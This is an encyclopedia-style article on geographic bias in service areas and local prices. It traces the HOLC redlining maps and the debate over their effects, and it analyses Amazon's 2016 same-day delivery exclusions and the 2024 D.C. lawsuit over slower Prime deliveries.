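# Geographic Bias in Automated Service Areas and Prices

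## Redlining and how location stands in for race

Companies that deliver parcels, sell internet access, insure cars or price rides decide area by area whether to offer a service and what to charge. Geographic bias in these decisions is a systematic difference in access or price between neighborhoods. In the United States, the subject draws most attention when Black and Hispanic neighborhoods get less service or pay more. This can happen even when race is not an input to the decision. The best-known example is the map of Amazon's same-day delivery areas in 2016, which critics compared with the redlining maps of the 1930s.

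Redlining means refusing or restricting loans, insurance or services in an area because of the race of the people who live there. Digital redlining is a newer, looser term for unequal treatment of neighborhoods through digital systems, whether or not anyone intended it. Around 2000, the business press used "weblining" to mean charging customers different prices according to their profiles, and some writers used "digital redlining" only for questions of access. The privacy scholar Chris Gilliard later popularized "digital redlining" and broadened it to cover any technology practice or investment decision that helps to "enforce class boundaries and discriminate against specific groups". Because digital redlining does not require intent, a company can truthfully deny redlining in the older sense without answering its critics' complaint.

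### The HOLC maps and their grades

Congress created the Home Owners' Loan Corporation (HOLC) in 1933 to rescue homeowners who had fallen behind on their mortgages in the Depression. By June 1936, the agency had bought about a million troubled loans from lenders and refinanced them on easier terms, over 15 years at 4.5 percent interest. HOLC started making maps late in this work. Its parent body, the Federal Home Loan Bank Board, was concerned about the long-term value of the real estate the government now had a stake in and about the health of the lending industry. Between 1935 and 1940, HOLC drew "residential security" maps of 239 cities (Aaronson, Hartley and Mazumder, 2021, *The Effects of the 1930s HOLC “Redlining” Maps*).

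Each map divided a city into areas and gave every area a letter and a color. Field staff filled in a printed form for each one with the help of local brokers, appraisers and lenders. *The HOLC Maps* (Fishback, LaVoice and colleagues, 2023) reports that in Cleveland 19 realtors assisted with 189 area descriptions, and a smaller group of real estate and city planning figures then reviewed the whole map. The criteria included the age and condition of the housing, access to transport and parks, the economic status of the residents, and their race and ethnicity.

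| Grade | Color | HOLC's description, in short | What lenders did there, by HOLC's account |
|---|---|---|---|
| A ("best") | Green | New, well planned, not yet fully built | Made their largest loans, up to 75–80 percent of the appraisal |
| B | Blue | Fully built, "still good" but no longer the newest | Held loans 10 to 15 percent under the limit |
| C | Yellow | Aging, with deed restrictions expiring and "infiltration of a lower grade population" | Lent a smaller share of the value than in A or B |
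| D ("hazardous") | Red | Areas where the decline under way in C had already happened | Lent on the most conservative terms, or refused |

Race was an explicit factor in the grades. The forms included a question about the "infiltration" of Black or foreign families. According to its description, one D area in Tacoma, Washington, might have been a "low yellow" if not for the Black and "low class Foreign" families living there. In the large northern cities that Fishback, LaVoice and co-authors studied, more than 95 percent of Black homeowners lived in D zones, which were colored red, but 92 percent of the homeowners in those zones were white. Someone who assumed that homeowners in a red zone were Black would therefore have been wrong about most of them.

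### What the maps caused

The historian Kenneth Jackson first connected the maps with redlining, in a 1980 article and then in his book *Crabgrass Frontier*. He argued that private lenders and the Federal Housing Administration (FHA), which insured mortgages, obtained copies of the maps and used them to guide lending. Hillier (2003), in *Redlining and the Homeowners' Loan Corporation*, traces the word "redlining" to community groups in Chicago's Austin neighborhood in the late 1960s, who used it for the lines that lenders and insurers admitted drawing around areas they would not serve. Many people now suppose that the word comes from HOLC's red shading. Scholars have since divided over Jackson's thesis, and Markley (2024), in *Federal 'redlining' maps*, calls the two positions "HOLC Culpablism" and "HOLC Scepticism".

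Hillier objects first that private lenders had little access to the maps. The Board had only 50 to 60 copies made of each map, treated them as confidential and gave none to private interests. Lenders were also already avoiding the areas graded red. HOLC's own forms recorded places where no mortgage money was available, and the Mortgage Conference of New York was circulating block-level maps to its member banks as early as 1932. HOLC made more than 60 percent of its Philadelphia loans in areas that it later colored red. Hillier examined mortgages in that city from the decade after the map and found that the grades did not explain differences in lending, except that interest rates were higher in the red areas. This exception matters because more expensive loans also restrict credit.

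Aaronson and co-authors reply that the Board spread the method even where it kept the maps confidential. Its monthly journal, with a circulation of 6,000, explained how neighborhood demographics related to mortgage finance, and the Board offered lenders instructions for making their own security maps with the same four categories. More recently, *How the Federal Home Loan Bank Board Shared Home Owners Loan Corporation* (Reaves, Newton and colleagues, 2026) argues that the Board knew how lenders would use the maps, and that the maps started race-based mapping in private industry. The second claim is hard to reconcile with the New York maps of 1932. There is stronger support for the claim that a federal body helped standardize the practice, and that claim does not depend on any banker having seen a particular map.

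Aaronson and colleagues instead studied what happened after HOLC drew its lines. They used digitized maps of 149 cities to compare quarter-mile-deep strips on either side of each boundary. People in neighboring strips share much the same jobs, buses and parks, so those things cannot easily explain a gap that opens between them. But the strips already differed before HOLC drew anything. The economists therefore built a set of comparison boundaries, weighted to match the racial and housing history of the real ones, and measured how much more the two sides diverged at the real boundaries. They also ran the test on a subset of HOLC borders that looked arbitrary, such as lines that staff may have drawn merely to close a polygon. The two sides of those borders had not differed beforehand.

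Both tests suggested that lower grades led to lasting declines in home ownership, house values and rents, and to more segregation. The maps could account for an estimated 15 to 30 percent of the gaps between D and C neighborhoods in home ownership and in the Black share of residents from 1950 to 1980, and for 40 percent of the gap in house values. Along borders between C and B neighborhoods, they could account for about half of the gaps in home ownership and house values, even though almost no Black residents lived on either side of those borders before the maps. Many of the effects weakened after 1970, perhaps because Congress had begun to outlaw discrimination in housing and credit.

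Two further comparisons are between mapped and unmapped cities. HOLC surveyed only cities of 40,000 people or more, and Aaronson and co-authors found that home ownership, house values and rents fell in cities just above that size relative to cities just below it. The American Sociological Association's *New Deal Housing Programs Dramatically Increased Contemporary Segregation* describes a study of more than 650 cities in which those that HOLC appraised became more segregated than the rest, with the gap emerging in the 1940s and 1950s. Since mapped cities tended to be larger already, the comparison near the cutoff isolates the effect of mapping better, though it covers only small cities.

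Fishback, LaVoice and co-authors asked why the lines fell where they did. They matched almost 300,000 addresses to the 1930 and 1940 censuses. In 1930, at least five years before the first map, house prices were already 9 percent lower on the D side of a future C–D boundary than on the C side, and the Black share of residents was 5 percentage points higher. Within the D zones, Black neighborhoods were poorer than white ones. If the mapmakers had simply downgraded sound neighborhoods because Black families lived in them, one would expect the Black neighborhoods in those zones to be better off than the white ones.

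Fishback and colleagues found a suspicious cluster of Black households just inside the boundaries of D zones, the lowest grade, as though staff had moved some lines outward to include them. Moving every such boundary 100 meters inward would have raised about a fifth of the Black households in D zones to a C. Correcting only for the excess households in the cluster would have raised a few percent. They conclude that racial bias in drawing the maps explains between 4 and 20 percent of the concentration of Black households in D zones.

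That range measures only bias in where the lines were placed. It takes as given neighborhoods already shaped by restrictive deeds, job discrimination and earlier refusals to lend, as Fishback, LaVoice and co-authors say explicitly. Their result and the boundary estimates also conflict less than they seem to, because one concerns how the lines were drawn and the other what happened afterward. The disagreement is over why gaps widened along the lines. If lenders never saw the maps, the cause may be forces that had already divided the neighborhoods and continued after the 1930s. The result for cities near the population cutoff is the hardest to explain this way, since such forces should have had much the same effect in a city of 38,000 as in one of 42,000.

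The evidence on the FHA is clearer. Congress founded it in 1934 to insure mortgages made by private lenders, and borrowers with its insurance got lower interest rates, longer terms and smaller down payments. *New Evidence on Redlining by Federal Housing Programs in the 1930s* (Fishback, Rose and colleagues, 2021) uses more than 16,000 loans collected from county land records in Baltimore, Peoria and Greensboro, because the FHA had destroyed its own records of where the loans it insured were located. HOLC had made about 10 percent of its Baltimore loans to Black borrowers, who were 4 percent of the city's homeowners, and in the other two cities the Black share of its loans was close to the Black share of homeowners. The FHA insured no loans to Black borrowers in Peoria and one in Greensboro, which had about 1,300 Black homeowners.

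In Baltimore, the Federal Housing Administration (FHA) insured 25 loans to Black homeowners. Eleven of them lived in Morgan Park, a well-off neighborhood that a Black college had developed for Black residents. Its covenants kept everyone else out, which prevented the racial mixing that FHA manuals warned against. The agency insured loans in the same geographic pattern before and after the Home Owners' Loan Corporation (HOLC) maps existed. One surviving FHA map of Greensboro has a red pencil line across the middle of the city, with nearly every insured loan on one side.

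Three cities are a small sample, but a newer, broader study found a similar pattern. Hamm (2026), in *Exclusionary federal mortgage lending widened racial wealth gap in the US*, describes a study of more than 100,000 paper mortgage records from 38 states. Black borrowers received 2 percent of FHA loans and 5 percent of Veterans Administration loans between 1935 and 1947, when Black Americans made up 10 percent of the population and 10 percent of veterans.

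The HOLC maps probably did less than popular accounts suppose, and other institutions did more. In Penn LDI's *One Agency's Maps Are Known for Documenting Redlining*, Hillier calls the maps "not the smoking gun" and treats them as a stand-in for racist practices across government and private lending. *Pair HOLC Maps with FHA Maps to Tell a More Complete Story* (Brown, 2023) quotes the historian Robert Gioielli, who worries that attention to federal officials hides the local private actors who endorsed the same policies in every city. An overlap between a modern service map and the HOLC grades is therefore good evidence that disadvantage has stayed in the same places, but weak evidence that HOLC put it there.

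### Why a ZIP code still predicts race

The Fair Housing Act of 1968 banned racial discrimination in housing, but neighborhoods remained segregated. In the areas that HOLC had graded D, Black residents made up 46 percent of the population in 1980 and 36 percent in 2010, compared with roughly 13 percent of the national population. By 2010 their share in the C areas was 29 percent, so the two grades no longer differed much in racial makeup. ZIP codes, the US postal areas, predict race because of present-day segregation.

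A variable of this sort is a proxy, meaning that it carries information about a trait the system does not use directly. Suppose a city has two ZIP codes of 10,000 people each. In the first, 80 percent of residents are Black, and in the second 10 percent are. A company that serves only the second, for whatever reason, reaches 1,000 of the city's 9,000 Black residents, or 11 percent, and 9,000 of its 11,000 other residents, or 82 percent, without using any data on race. The effect is smaller in less segregated cities. If both ZIP codes were 45 percent Black, a resident's ZIP code would give no information about race, and serving only one would exclude half of each group.

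Income explains only part of the link between place and race. In *Position*, Saxena, Horn and colleagues (2024) cite ethnographic research finding that Black families earning at least $100,000 a year tend to live in neighborhoods with the same disadvantages as those of the average white family earning $30,000 or less. A company that scores the neighborhood instead of the household will therefore give low scores to many Black customers who could afford what it sells. Location can also stand in for national origin and source of income, such as a housing voucher, so a single ZIP code may be a proxy for several traits.

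Deleting race from the data, which computer scientists call "fairness through unawareness", is not enough to prevent bias because, as Saxena and colleagues explain, historical data contain the same racial pattern in other columns and often in the outcomes too. A model fitted to past orders can match the racial map quite closely from ZIP codes alone. Without ZIP codes, much of the information may remain in the age of the housing, the average rent or the distance to a warehouse. In a historical example, Fishback, LaVoice and co-authors judge that the neighborhoods with the largest shares of Black residents would almost certainly have received a D on the HOLC maps even if HOLC's staff had not known who lived there, because housing and incomes also pointed to a low grade.

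Deleting every proxy for race can also remove information that a business has a legitimate use for, since a ZIP code may carry both. Saxena and co-authors give the example of local crime rates in mortgage underwriting. Other researchers have tried to "repair" such variables by removing the part that tracks race, but later work found that this does not succeed in practice. A company that holds no data on race also cannot tell whether its areas divide people by race unless it checks them against census figures.

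### How a company draws an area or sets a local price

A service area is the set of places where a company offers a given service. To draw one, the company first picks a geographic unit. ZIP codes are convenient because every delivery address has one, but the company could also use a circle around a warehouse, or census tracts or block groups, which are both smaller than most urban ZIP codes. A small Black neighborhood can be averaged into a large, mostly white ZIP code, or it can get a low score of its own if the unit is a block group. Geographers use the term "modifiable areal unit problem" for the way results change when the same places are grouped into different areas.

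The next step is to make a prediction for each unit. A delivery company might estimate demand from the number of existing subscribers and cost from the distance to its nearest depot, while an insurer estimates the risk of a claim. Even measuring distance involves a judgment, because straight-line distance, road distance and travel time can rank the same neighborhoods differently. Saxena and co-authors mention houses that are the same road distance from a hospital but whose residents take very different times to get there because of traffic or poor public transport.

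The company then applies a cutoff or a formula. It might serve every ZIP code with more than a set number of expected orders a week. To set a price, it might multiply a base amount by a local factor. With a base premium of $1,000, two drivers who differ only in address would pay $1,300 and $900 if their local factors were 1.3 and 0.9. Someone may then edit the service area, filling a gap or trimming a corner to make delivery routes practical.

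The FHA's 1935 procedure had the same basic structure. It measured the share of households in each city block that were not white, with a cutoff of 10 percent. Staff then joined groups of four or more adjoining blocks above the cutoff into "non-white" areas and sorted the remaining blocks by average rent. The FHA measured race directly, but a company that measures demand, cost or risk instead can still produce a similar map, because these can act as proxies for race. If the company then gathers new orders only from the areas it serves, its next forecast will favor those areas again. This is a feedback loop, in which a system's past decisions shape the data behind its next ones.

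None of these steps requires artificial intelligence. The prediction may come from a model fitted to past data, a fixed rule in a spreadsheet, or a manager who knows the city and circles some districts, and all three can produce the same map. Outsiders usually see only the result, by entering addresses on the website and noting which ones it accepts or what price it quotes, so they often cannot tell which method produced it.

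### Treatment, impact and what outsiders can prove

US law recognizes two forms of discrimination. Disparate treatment is treating people differently because of a protected trait such as race. Disparate impact occurs when a neutral rule burdens a protected group more than others without sufficient justification. A manager who excludes a ZIP code to avoid Black customers commits disparate treatment, even if the manager enters only the ZIP code into the system. If a model excludes the same ZIP code because it forecasts few orders there, the exclusion is at most disparate impact, and whether it qualifies depends partly on the strength of the company's justification.

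Saxena and co-authors list federal protections against both disparate treatment and disparate impact in housing, credit and employment. Parcel delivery and taxi rides fall outside these areas, so the same geographic pattern can be open to challenge under those statutes in one industry but not in another. Disparate impact is also the more contested doctrine, which matters most for the dispute over minimum home prices at Redfin, an online real estate brokerage.

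An outsider can measure how unequally a service area covers different groups by comparing the list of served ZIP codes with census data. Finding out whether the company had a sufficient reason for drawing the area that way, and whether anyone intended the result, mostly requires emails, code and forecasts that the company keeps private.

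## Amazon's same-day delivery maps, 2016

In 2015, Amazon began offering free same-day delivery on orders over $35 to members of Prime, its $99-a-year subscription program. The service started in 12 metropolitan areas and had reached 27 by April 2016, as Darrow reported in *Amazon Prime Relents on Same-Day Delivery to Roxbury* (2016). Amazon added ZIP codes one by one rather than opening a whole city at once, so some members had the service while others nearby, who paid the same fee, did not.

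On April 21, 2016, Bloomberg News published an analysis of these service areas by David Ingold, a graphics journalist, and Spencer Soper, who covered e-commerce. They found that in six large cities, Black residents were less likely than white residents to live where Amazon offered same-day delivery. About two weeks later, Amazon promised to serve every ZIP code in all 27 areas.

### How the reporters measured coverage

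In November 2015, Ingold and Soper were working out how many people Amazon's new same-day service could reach, for a holiday shopping story, when they noticed that it did not deliver to much of Chicago's South Side. *How a holiday shopping story led to an investigation of equal access*, published by Knight Lab, a journalism lab at Northwestern University, describes the investigation that followed.

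Amazon's website let shoppers check one ZIP code at a time, but the page's source code contained the whole list of served ZIP codes, which the reporters copied. They took the racial makeup of each block group from the Census Bureau's American Community Survey. Block groups can cross ZIP code boundaries, so Ingold used QGIS, a mapping program, to calculate where each one overlapped Amazon's service area, and then added up the totals in R, a statistics program. Analysts usually assume that people are spread evenly across a block group. If 40 percent of the area of a block group of 3,000 people lies inside a served ZIP code, they count 1,200 people as covered.

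The survey figures are rough for small areas. In one part of Chicago that Knight Lab shows, the survey estimates 687 Black residents with a margin of error of 389, so the true number could easily be 300 or 1,000. These errors partly cancel out over a whole city and could not produce gaps as large as those Bloomberg reported. The rest of the data came from Amazon's own list, so it had no sampling error.

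The reporters also asked Amazon where its Prime members and warehouses were, but Amazon refused to say. They could therefore measure only the raw gap, the difference between groups before accounting for anything else. An adjusted gap would have shown how much of that difference remained between neighborhoods with the same level of Prime membership and the same distance from a warehouse.

### What the maps showed

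GeekWire summarized Bloomberg's results for the six cities. Some details in the table come from two articles. *Amazon same-day delivery less likely in black areas, report says* is a USA Today story that the Seattle television station KING 5 carried, and *You Can't Use Amazon Prime's Same-Day Service* (Johnson, 2016) covers Chicago.

| City | Main areas without same-day delivery | Bloomberg's result |
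|---|---|---|
| Atlanta | Southern parts of the city | 96 percent of white residents covered; Black residents about half as likely to be |
| Boston | The three ZIP codes of Roxbury | Every ZIP code bordering Roxbury covered |
| Chicago | Much of the South Side, home to 472,000 people | 98 percent of white, 94 percent of Hispanic and 54 percent of Black residents covered |
| Dallas | Some mostly Black neighborhoods | Black residents about half as likely as white residents to be covered |
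| New York | The Bronx and some mostly Black parts of Queens | Manhattan, Brooklyn and Staten Island covered |
| Washington | The mostly Black southeastern quadrant | Black residents about half as likely as white residents to be covered |

A coverage ratio is the percentage of one group living inside a service area divided by the percentage of another group living inside it. In Chicago, 54% of Black residents and 98% of white residents lived inside Amazon's same-day delivery area, a ratio of 0.55.

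Some coverage overstated the finding. Atlanta Black Star's headline, *Amazon Same-Day Delivery Only Available in White Areas*, does not fit Chicago, where more than half of Black residents had the service. Johnson lists Austin, Lawndale, Garfield Park and Woodlawn among the largely non-white Chicago neighborhoods that Amazon covered. In Boston, Amazon delivered to Mattapan, a largely Black district, according to Metro's *Why don't Roxbury residents qualify for free same-day Amazon Prime deliveries?* These maps are inconsistent with a blanket rule against Black neighborhoods.

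Some cities had little or no gap. Craig Berman, Amazon's vice president for global communications, cited Los Angeles, Seattle, San Francisco and Philadelphia as evidence that the company wanted to serve as many people as possible. Business Insider's *Some Amazon Prime services seem to exclude many predominantly black zip codes* confirms that Seattle had the service everywhere. But if a company serves an entire city, coverage is equal by definition, however segregated the city is. The four cities are therefore weak evidence about how Amazon chose between neighborhoods when it did not serve them all. Bloomberg also did not pick its six cities at random, so the result for those six does not necessarily hold for all 27.

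### Amazon's explanation

Amazon gave several news outlets the same list of factors: the distance to its nearest warehouse, local demand, the number of Prime members in an area, and whether its delivery partners could deliver until 9 p.m. every day, including Sunday. Berman said that the ethnic makeup of neighborhoods was not among the data Amazon looked at when it drew the maps. "Demographics play no role in it. Zero," he said. Bloomberg's reporters wrote that they had no evidence to the contrary.

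Distance explains some of the exclusions better than others. Berman told Bloomberg that Chicago's South Side was too far from the warehouse in Kenosha, Wisconsin, which is north of the city. Yet Amazon delivered to Oak Lawn, a mostly white suburb that Johnson places eight miles farther south than the South Side neighborhoods. Distance explains almost none of the exclusion in Boston. In Boston Magazine's *Amazon Offers Same-Day Delivery Everywhere in Boston*, a Roxbury resident who had been a Prime member for three years complained that people a 15-minute walk away could get the service. Berman called Roxbury an "anomaly".

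Low Prime membership is a more plausible reason for the exclusions. MIT Technology Review's *Amazon Prime or Amazon Redline?* (2016) reports Amazon's position that an excluded ZIP code within a city typically had too few members to justify sending vans. The investment bank Piper Jaffray found that about 70 percent of US households earning $112,000 or more belonged to Prime, compared with 43 percent of those earning between $21,400 and $41,000.

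Income cannot fully explain the exclusions, however. In Chicago, New York, Boston and Atlanta, some of the excluded areas had higher average incomes than areas Amazon covered. *Spatial Fairness* (2024) cites the Bloomberg analysis to make this point. The point is correct, but it is not evidence against Amazon's explanation, because the company said it looked at membership and demand, and two neighborhoods with equal incomes can differ in both. Fried, Goodchild and colleagues (2024), in *Evaluating spatial inequity in last-mile delivery*, fitted a model to a 2017 federal travel survey that asked people how many packages they had received in the past month. White respondents ordered more often than others even after controlling for income, education and several other characteristics. A rule based purely on demand could therefore favor white neighborhoods over equally well-off Black ones. However,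 package orders are not the same as Prime memberships, and people may order less where delivery is slow.

The third factor, the delivery partners, is the hardest to check because only Amazon and its couriers know how often it affected the map. Amazon could not use the US Postal Service for same-day orders and relied on a mix of its own drivers and local couriers, as Brueck explained in *Is Amazon Prime Too White?* (2016). If couriers were scarce in a neighborhood or preferred not to work there in the evening, that would have shaped Amazon's map too.

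### How automated the decision was

Later accounts often treat the case as one of artificial intelligence. Mozilla's *Amazon's algorithm used to determine speed delivery options discriminated against shoppers*, an entry in a database of AI incidents, attributes the exclusions to a "predictive algorithm". Retail Dive wrote in 2016 that Amazon's algorithms "no doubt crunched the numbers". Amazon did not disclose how it chose the areas, so neither source had a company description of the system.

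Amazon's disclosures are equally consistent with a forecasting model choosing the delivery areas and a manager choosing them with a spreadsheet. The last factor on Amazon's list suggests that people were involved at some point, because a company has to negotiate with a courier before it can promise evening deliveries. It is unclear whether anyone at Amazon had looked at the racial pattern before Bloomberg published it.

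Senator Ed Markey of Massachusetts wrote to Amazon's chief executive, Jeff Bezos, requesting the full list of criteria for same-day delivery and an explanation of how the company weighed them, according to The Hill's *Senator concerned Amazon excluding minorities from same-day delivery*. Amazon's public statement that week promised service to Roxbury but did not give the weights. Without them, outsiders cannot tell whether a ZIP code was excluded because of membership, distance or a lack of couriers, which limits any judgment about who or what was responsible.

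### How a cutoff enlarges a small difference

A modest difference in Prime membership can produce gaps as large as these. A hypothetical city has ten ZIP codes of 20,000 people each, and every resident is either white or Black. Five ZIP codes are 80 percent white, and 30 percent of their residents belong to Prime. The other five are 80 percent Black, and 20 percent of their residents belong. The company serves every ZIP code where at least 25 percent of residents are members.

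It will serve only the five mostly white ZIP codes. Those five contain 80,000 of the city's 100,000 white residents and 20,000 of its 100,000 Black residents, so coverage is 80 percent for white residents and 20 percent for Black residents. This 60-point difference in coverage results from a 10-point difference in membership.

The cutoff enlarges the gap by turning a difference of degree into a yes or a no. With a cutoff of 15 percent the company would serve all ten ZIP codes, and with a cutoff of 35 percent it would serve none, so the gap would be zero in both cases. This also suggests why the gap could differ so much between cities even if Amazon applied the same rule everywhere. If every neighborhood in a city met the cutoff, as may have happened in Seattle, segregation would not have produced a gap in service.

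The result hardly changes if we count only Prime members. Suppose white and Black residents of each ZIP code join at the same rate. The city then has 28,000 white members, of whom 24,000 (86 percent) can get same-day delivery, and 22,000 Black members, of whom 6,000 (27 percent) can. Eligibility depends on how many of a member's neighbors have joined, so a Black member in an excluded ZIP code pays the full fee without getting same-day delivery.

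The rule may also create a feedback loop. Amazon said that service would expand as more neighbors joined, but same-day delivery is one of the reasons to join, and people in excluded ZIP codes do not have it. If membership rose from 30 to 35 percent in neighborhoods with the service and stayed at 20 percent in those without it, the gap between them would grow from 10 points to 15.

Researchers in computing and logistics have used the Amazon case to study this kind of trade-off. *Maximizing coverage while ensuring fairness* (2020) cites it as an example of what happens when a planner tries only to reach as many people as possible, along with New York's bike-sharing network, which neglected many low-income neighborhoods and communities of color. If the company in the invented city can afford to serve only five ZIP codes, choosing the five mostly white ones reaches 30,000 members. Choosing three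 mostly white and two mostly Black ones reaches 26,000, or 13 percent fewer, but covers 56 percent of white residents and 44 percent of Black residents, which reduces the gap from 60 percentage points to 12. The size of the trade-off in the real cities depends on membership figures that Amazon kept private.

Chen, Thomas and Wang (2020), in *Same-Day Delivery with Fair Customer Service*, tried to make service fairer through the daily routing of vans. In their model, orders come in during the day from several regions, and a dispatcher who cannot foresee them assigns vehicles to meet each deadline. They used reinforcement learning, in which a program improves by trial and error, to find policies that raise both the overall share of requests served and the share in the worst-served region. When customers expected a high level of service, these policies eventually did better than one that ignored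 fairness. This method can help only neighborhoods already in a company's service area, and Roxbury was outside Amazon's.

### The comparison with redlining

Within days, critics linked the maps to redlining. The Christian Science Monitor's *Is Amazon same-day delivery service racist?*, dated April 23, quotes Rafi Letzter of the website Tech Insider, who wrote that the rollout reflected segregation "created by decades of redlining". Letzter added that Amazon served white neighborhoods first in cities where the rollout had been slower. He contrasted those cities with Los Angeles, which he wrongly cited as a majority-Black city.

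Jovan Scott Lewis, a professor at the University of California, Berkeley, made the argument most fully in the USA Today story. He said Amazon's algorithm works from "an inherited cartography of previous redlining efforts", and so discrimination "continues to be reproduced". On April 25, MIT Technology Review referred to redlining in its headline and recalled that Google had faced a similar charge over its fiber internet service. That June, in The New York Times, Kate Crawford, who studies the social effects of AI, likened the areas Amazon had passed over to those that mortgage lenders had redlined in the middle of the twentieth century. *Artificial Intelligence's White Guy Problem*, her essay, argued that worry about superintelligent machines distracts from the discrimination already present in automated systems.

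Lewis's claim, unlike Crawford's, is about causes. Lewis argues that past refusals to lend helped to segregate cities and hold down Black wealth, so a company that follows today's demand will repeat the old pattern. There is good evidence for parts of this argument. Federal mortgage insurance largely bypassed Black borrowers, and Amazon itself said that it went where its members were. It is much less certain how much of the difference in membership comes from redlining rather than from other causes of segregation and unequal income.

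Crawford claims that the two sets of areas look alike. That likeness could be measured, but none of these writers reported doing so. They gave no figure for how much of the excluded territory lay in areas that HOLC had graded D, and did not compare the overlap with what present-day segregation alone would produce. That comparison is needed because almost any map that follows race in these cities will resemble the HOLC maps to some degree. The likeness may well be real, but in 2016 the claim rested on people looking at maps and on what they knew of the cities.

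Not everyone thought the comparison was fair. John Haber, who runs a supply chain consulting firm, told USA Today that it was logical to base the decision on density, not race. Keith Hollingsworth, a business professor at Morehouse College in Atlanta, agreed that the exclusions were not necessarily intentional but thought Amazon should have taken extra steps to check for them. He suggested that a team with more Black and Hispanic members might have noticed the pattern. The two views are compatible, since density could explain why a company would draw such a map but not why nobody checked it before it went live.

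### The reversal

Boston acted first. On April 26, Senator Markey wrote to Bezos. He accepted Amazon's right to use its own business analysis but objected to a company serving the vast majority of an area while leaving out a few neighborhoods where low-income and minority residents live. The same day, Mayor Martin Walsh's office said it was clear that Amazon would keep excluding Roxbury. About three hours later, Walsh announced that the company would serve the whole city. Darrow could not establish why Amazon had changed its decision.

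Representative Bobby Rush of Chicago called for the Federal Trade Commission to investigate and raised the matter on the floor of the House. govinfo, the federal government's document service, lists remarks there on April 28 about same-day delivery in mostly Black ZIP codes. Amazon then wrote to Rush promising to serve the South Side in the coming weeks, and it made a similar promise for the Bronx. The reporters could follow the changes as they happened because a script they had written checked Amazon's list of ZIP codes several times a day and emailed them when it changed.

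*Amazon Bows To Pressure To Bring Same-Day Deliveries To Poor Areas* (Vanian, 2016) reports that on May 6 Amazon promised to extend the service to every ZIP code in the 27 cities "very shortly", though it was still looking for couriers in some of them. Amazon made the promise in a statement to the Congressional Black Caucus, which Bloomberg obtained. The caucus, which represents Black members of Congress, had told Amazon that it was monitoring the situation and supported calls for an investigation. By then Amazon was already delivering in Roxbury, ten days after agreeing under pressure to serve the neighborhood.

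Amazon extended service to Roxbury so quickly that it is hard to believe no courier could have served the neighborhood before. More likely, the company could have paid for one but didn't think the extra orders were worth the expense until the exclusion became a political problem. The expense was not trivial, since Retail Dive notes that Amazon's shipping costs had risen 42 percent in a year, to $3.28 billion for the first quarter of 2016. But MIT Technology Review remarked that losing money on its services had never stopped Amazon before.

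Amazon also said in the statement that it would not launch the service in any new region until it had a carrier for every ZIP code there. A rule like this prevents gaps within a city without anyone having to measure race. But one ZIP code without a carrier can delay the service for the rest of the region, including other Black neighborhoods.

### Delivery coverage since 2016

The best later evidence on who lives inside delivery zones is about food. For Brookings' *Delivering to deserts* (2022), Caroline George and Adie Tomer asked Amazon, Instacart, Uber Eats and Walmart for the ZIP codes where they delivered groceries or prepared meals in the third quarter of 2021, and all four supplied them. Amazon's data covered Amazon Fresh and Whole Foods deliveries, not parcels.

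At least one of the four companies delivered to 93 percent of the US population, and to 99 percent in metropolitan areas of more than a million people. George and Tomer also looked at "food deserts", which are low-income census tracts where many people live far from a supermarket or have no car to reach one. At least one company delivered to 90 percent of the people in these tracts. In the very large metropolitan areas, 79 percent of food desert residents lived where all four delivered, compared with 74 percent of the whole population. Most of the people whom no company served were rural.

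This is very different from 2016, when the excluded neighborhoods lay inside big cities. But Brookings gives no breakdown by race, so its figures cannot show whether the gap between Black and white residents has closed. Brookings also pools the companies, so a ZIP code that Amazon skipped would still count as served if Walmart delivered there. People can also live inside a delivery zone without being able to use the service. In one Chicago neighborhood that all four companies served in full, only 30 percent of households had a broadband subscription.

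Other researchers have studied who is exposed to delivery traffic. Fried and colleagues estimated deliveries and traffic in 41 metropolitan areas. By their most conservative measure, people of color were exposed to about 35 percent more delivery van traffic than white residents, while ordering less than half as many packages. These estimates come from a model built on survey answers and census data, not from counts of vans. A study of the Seattle area also found that neighborhoods within about two miles of an Amazon delivery station or sorting center had twice as much delivery traffic as those farther away, housed more low-income residents and people of color, and ordered 14 percent fewer packages than average, according to the University of Washington's *Seattle metro residents near Amazon delivery stations face more pollution* (2023).

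*Logistics Sprawl and Environmental Justice* (2026) traces the traffic to the location of warehouses and highways, not to where the most frequent shoppers live. In 2016, Amazon cited distance from its warehouses to explain its service areas, but the company decides where those warehouses go. The South Side was a long drive from the warehouse in Kenosha, so it got no same-day service. Around Seattle, the neighborhoods nearest the warehouses have a larger share of residents of color than the rest of the region, and being close mainly brings them traffic.

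A list of served ZIP codes also doesn't show how fast packages arrive. Years after Amazon promised full coverage, the attorney general of the District of Columbia sued the company, alleging that it had secretly ended its fastest deliveries to two mostly Black ZIP codes in Washington. ABC News' *Lawsuit* reports that members there kept paying for Prime.

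## Amazon's delivery exclusion in Washington, D.C., 2022–2026

The Washington lawsuit was about slow Prime deliveries to addresses that Amazon still served. In June 2022, Amazon stopped sending its own branded trucks into two ZIP codes east of the Anacostia River, 20019 and 20020, and gave all its Prime deliveries there to outside carriers such as UPS and the US Postal Service. Deliveries became much slower, but the approximately 48,000 Prime members there still paid the full fee, by then $139 a year or $14.99 a month.

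Brian Schwalb, the District of Columbia's attorney general, sued Amazon in December 2024, accusing it of deceiving customers. Amazon resumed its own deliveries in April 2026 and settled the case that October for $8.25 million.

### The change of carriers

Amazon called the change a delivery "exclusion", according to the D.C. Office of the Attorney General's *Attorney General Schwalb Sues Amazon for Secretly Excluding Ward 7 & 8*, the press release announcing the suit. The office alleged that Amazon knew the outside carriers were often slower and did not tell current or prospective members about the switch.

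Axios' *D.C. sues Amazon for excluding majority Black ZIP codes from Prime delivery* (2024) lists Anacostia, Kenilworth, Deanwood and Fort Dupont among the neighborhoods affected. In a court filing quoted by Smart Cities Dive, the District calls the area east of the river "historically the most underserved part of the District" and says two-thirds of it lies within the two ZIP codes. Amazon had passed over this part of the city before. Its 2016 same-day delivery map left out the southeastern quadrant, and in 2017 the local news site DCist reported that Amazon's restaurant delivery service skipped some Washington neighborhoods, including one of these two ZIP codes.

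The reasons Amazon gave in 2016 for leaving areas out, low demand and low Prime membership, do not fit here. Nearly half the people in the two ZIP codes belonged to Prime, and ABC News reports that members there had ordered more than 4.5 million packages in four years. The city argued that they were more likely to depend on Amazon because they had fewer shops nearby.

Both sides describe the exclusion as a deliberate decision by people at Amazon. The complaint, as quoted in MediaPost's *Amazon Accused Of Duping Prime Subs In Washington*, alleges that the company acted "deliberately -- and secretly". Kelly Nantel, an Amazon spokesperson, disputed the charge of deception but called the change a "deliberate choice". Neither attributed it to a model that had learned from past data which areas to avoid. Software may well have assigned each package to a carrier, but if so, it was implementing Amazon's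 decision.

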